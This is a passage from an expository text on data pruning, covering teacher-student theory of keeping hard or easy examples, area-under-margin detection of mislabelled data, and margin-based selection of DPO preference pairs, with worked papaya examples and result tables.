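They used the replica method from statistical physics to derive the student's error for large n and p in a fixed ratio. According to *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), this method has given results about perceptrons since the 1980s that rigorous techniques could not obtain. Simulations with 200 measurements matched the formulas closely.

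Without pruning, the student's error falls like 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as much data. With an ideal probe, which has the same weights as the teacher, training on a fixed fraction of hard examples makes the error fall exponentially at first and then return to the 1/n rate. If the fraction shrinks as the original data set grows, the error keeps falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each additional random example carries less information about the teacher than the last, whereas under the best pruning the information per example approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, so the rest comes from the choice of examples. Sorscher and colleagues therefore attribute part of the gain to information about the teacher that the probe already contains.

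Choosing examples with small margins is right only when data are plentiful. Suppose we have 1,000 labelled papayas with 1,000 measurements each, keep 100, and use the simple learner from the last section, which sets w to the average of yx. Each papaya we keep contributes its margin in the direction of the true weights and random noise in the other 999 directions. The noise in the average has a length of about 3.2 whichever papayas we keep.

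| 100 papayas kept | Average margin | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest margins | 0.06 | 49% |
| Random | 0.80 | 42% |
| Largest margins | 2.06 | 32% |

A papaya close to the boundary gives almost no information about which way the boundary faces. When there are many more examples than measurements, a student that fits them all already gets the rough direction right, and those near the boundary determine its exact position. Sorscher and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce.

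A probe with the teacher's weights has already solved the task, so an imperfect probe is the more relevant case. If the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's is θ degrees, the probe mislabels a fraction θ/180 of fresh inputs. At 10 degrees, the probe is right 94% of the time, and pruning a large data set to less than 24% of its original size brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the probe is right 89% of the time, and the limit is 46%. The examples closest to an imperfect probe's boundary may be far from the teacher's boundary.

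### From perceptrons to photographs

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. There, and also on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning a larger share of the examples as the data set grew made the error fall faster than the usual power law.

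On ImageNet, however, they measured difficulty by memorisation, not by the margin. Memorisation is how much a photograph's presence in the training set raises the probability that the network labels it correctly, and it takes a great deal of computation to measure. Of the eight existing scores they compared, only a few let a network trained on about 80% of ImageNet match one trained on all of it. The distance from a photograph to the nearest cluster of similar ones, which takes less computation and needs no labels, did about as well as long as at least 70–80% of the data was kept. Every score removed some classes more than others, and accuracy dropped unless this was corrected. The ImageNet results are good evidence that about a fifth of that data set is redundant, but weak evidence about margins.

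Fine-tuning allowed much more pruning. A network already trained on a larger version of ImageNet performed as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. Both the scoring model and the student started with far more information than the pruned data contained.

For language data, *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) finds that the features matter more than the selection rule. Applying two different rules to the same features gives more similar subsets than applying one rule to two different sets of features.

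### Later tests of the rule

In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) studied how to select examples without seeing their labels, using a surrogate model's predictions. They confirmed that examples with uncertain predictions are usually the best choice, but that the reverse is true for some high-dimensional tasks and that picking the very hardest examples can fail badly. They also note that distance from the boundary is a good measure of uncertainty mainly when there are two classes and certain assumptions about the data hold.

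In an experiment with 34,345 images and 2,048 features, discarding up to 60% of the images did little harm to performance. Some subsets gave a lower error than the full sample, another case in which more data hurt. A surrogate model trained on 1,472 separate images selected examples about as well as one trained on 14,720. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' theory, in which a mediocre probe is good enough for choosing about half the data to keep, but not for choosing a twentieth.

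Margin scores do worst when most of the data is pruned. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, try to explain why random selection beats most scores when 30% of the data or less remains. Suppose a certain kind of papaya is ripe 90% of the time, and the scoring model correctly predicts a probability of 0.9. The squared difference between prediction and label is 0.01 for a ripe papaya and 0.81 for an unripe one, so the hardest 10% are all unripe. A student trained only on those predicts "unripe" and is wrong 90% of the time, however many papayas there were to begin with. Sorscher and colleagues' theory avoids this problem because its teacher never mislabels anything.

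Ayed and Hayou prove that this is general. If the score depends on noisy labels and the model class is flexible enough, then keeping too small a fraction of the examples leaves the trained model's error above the best achievable, even with unlimited data. They also show that, under mild conditions, any continuous score, with or without labels, has a task on which severe pruning does worse than random selection. Selection rules therefore need prior knowledge of the task, as learners do.

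To correct this, Ayed and Hayou use part of the budget for a random draw from the rejected examples and give those examples more weight. With 10,000 papayas like those above and a budget of 1,000, the shopper could keep the 900 hardest, all unripe, and 100 random ones from the other 9,100. About 99 of these 100 are ripe. If each of them counts 91 times, the weighted sample is again about 90% ripe. Ayed and Hayou do not claim that this reliably beats random selection, and having a few heavily weighted examples makes the result noisy.

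Kolossov and colleagues prove that in linear regression, weighting the examples to undo the selection can be arbitrarily many times worse than leaving them unweighted. Their proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, in which case choosing inputs by their position does not move the best-fitting line, so there is no bias to undo. If the relationship is curved, the line that best fits the selected region may be wrong elsewhere. Whether to weight the examples therefore depends on how far the user trusts the hypothesis class to contain the true relationship, which binary search also had to assume.

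### Hard example or wrong label?

A rule that keeps examples with low margins will also keep mislabelled ones. Suppose a rare variety of papaya stays green when ripe. A model trained on ordinary fruit gives the same negative margin to a ripe papaya of this variety and to an ordinary green papaya that someone has mislabelled as ripe. The rule keeps both, although the first example teaches the model something and the second misleads it.

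Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) track how margins change during training to find mislabelled examples, in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Suppose a photograph of a bird has the label "dog". Early in training, the network learns from the many correctly labelled birds and scores "bird" higher than "dog", so the photograph's margin is negative. The network memorises the wrong label only later. The area under the margin (AUM) is an example's network margin, calculated as if the assigned label were correct and averaged over all passes through the data up to a chosen stopping point. Averaging matters because the margins of a clean and a mislabelled example can cross several times during training.

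Zero is a poor cut-off because many correctly labelled examples can fall below it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled photographs had a negative AUM when researchers had corrupted 40% of the labels. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off using examples whose labels are certainly wrong. With 45,000 photographs in ten classes, they would move about 4,100 random ones to an invented eleventh class. They then discard every other photograph whose AUM is below the 99th percentile for that class. A second run moves different photographs to the invented class, so that those moved in the first run can be checked too. Both runs stop about halfway, so together they take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

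| Data set | Share removed | Test error before | Test error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVision50 (web images) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K (web images) | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The method helped most on images whose labels came from web searches, and not at all on carefully labelled ImageNet. Removing photographs at random from CIFAR-100 always raised the error, so the gains there come from choosing which ones to remove.

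The score works only if the network learns the right answer from similar examples. If 40% of all birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a high score for birds, and the wrong labels no longer stand out. Pleiss and colleagues tested this kind of systematic error by giving 40% of each class the label of the next class. On CIFAR-10, cleaning reduced the network's error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while a network trained on the correct labels alone had an error of 10.8%. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, cleaning reduced the error from 43.3% to 12.5%. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies the same average to boosted trees, over trees instead of training passes, and also treats a negative margin as a sign of either uncertainty or a wrong label.

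### Theories of when less data is better

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds imperfect labels to the teacher-student setting. It uses three linear rules: the true one, one that labels the training data, and one that scores the margins. The paper compares selection rules that keep the same share of the examples, in the limit of plentiful data. When the scorer is nearly perfect, keeping the hard examples is best if the labeller is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easy ones is best if the labeller is poor. This is because a labeller whose boundary is tilted from the true one is wrong most often near the true boundary and agrees with the true rule far from it.

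These results compare ways of pruning to a fixed share of the data, not pruning with keeping all of it. In their simulations, training on the full data set worked better in three of four cases. Pruning to hard examples worked better only when data were plentiful and the labeller was good.

One network then both labelled and scored ImageNet photographs. A network trained on 160,000 photographs did better by keeping easy examples, and one trained on 1.2 million did better by keeping hard ones. The larger data set improved both the network's labelling and its scoring, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

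Dohmatob and colleagues also try to explain conflicting results with language models. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, but 50.2% after fine-tuning on 114,000 examples. On the competition's hardest questions, the success rate instead rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest that the model was already a strong labeller for average questions but a weak one for hard questions. This may be right, but the model solved only 16.5% of the competition before fine-tuning, which is not a strong result, and the data sets differ in source as well as size.

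All of these theories assume a good scorer. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) prove that a selector cannot, in general, find the best subset from the sample alone. Their tasks contain about as many rare kinds of input as there are training examples, and the labels of a few kinds determine the labels of others. Only some kinds matter at test time. Someone who knew which ones could keep just the examples that determine their labels. A selector without this information has to preserve the labels of all kinds, which it cannot do with less than a third of the data.

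If the selector also has v fresh validation examples, its expected excess risk on the worst such task is at least a constant times n/(n + v). This risk can vanish only if the validation set is much larger than the training set, in which case the user could have trained on the validation set instead. The constant is at most about 0.00002, however, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that selectors lose much in practice. Inane and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which is to find a subset that produces nearly the same model as the full data. Their method matched existing ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

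### Preference pairs for language models

Developers often adjust a language model with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for this, each pair has an implicit reward margin:

m = ln(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)).

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability before tuning. If tuning has quadrupled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected response, m = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The DPO loss is the logistic loss from the last section applied to a multiple of m.

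Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep the pairs with the largest margins, reasoning that noise is less likely to have reversed a clear preference. They measure margins with two models. A small language model, tuned with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the data set, gives the implicit margin. A reward model, trained on preference data to rate responses, gives an external margin. They turn both margins into probabilities and combine them so that a very low margin from either model rules a pair out.

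The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 judged the answer of a tuned three-billion-parameter model to be better than a reference answer. Each selection contains 2,000 pairs.

| Data set | Random | Largest external margin | Largest implicit margin | Combined | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 46.50 | 66.25 | 30.75 | 83.25 | 36.75 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 84.25 | 82.25 | 92.25 | 90.25 | 92.00 |
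| General prompts (UltraFeedback) | 82.86 | 91.18 | 89.81 | 91.68 | 80.99 |

Choosing pairs with only one of the two scoring models can be worse than choosing at random. The implicit margin failed on summaries, and the external margin did slightly worse than random selection on dialogue, where Deng and colleagues suspect that the preferences were unlike those in the reward model's training data. Combining the two margins always came close to the best result. A larger model trained on 6,000 pairs chosen this way also did better than one trained on the full data set, which is ten times as large.

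Some of this gain does not come from the margin. On summaries, 2,000 random pairs beat the full data set by almost ten points. Every run made two passes over its data, so the full set took many more training steps, and overtraining may explain some of its disadvantage. In one variant of UltraFeedback, a third reward model chose the preferred response, so a large external margin there partly means that two reward models agree.

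Researchers disagree about whether to keep clear pairs or difficult ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes selecting by difficulty, while *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's quality depends on the model and the training method as well as on the pair itself. Deng and colleagues' results give some support to both views. For the small model, pairs with a margin near zero did worse than random ones on all three data sets, with either scoring model. But for an eight-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, pairs with two very similar responses beat random pairs by 3 to 5 points.
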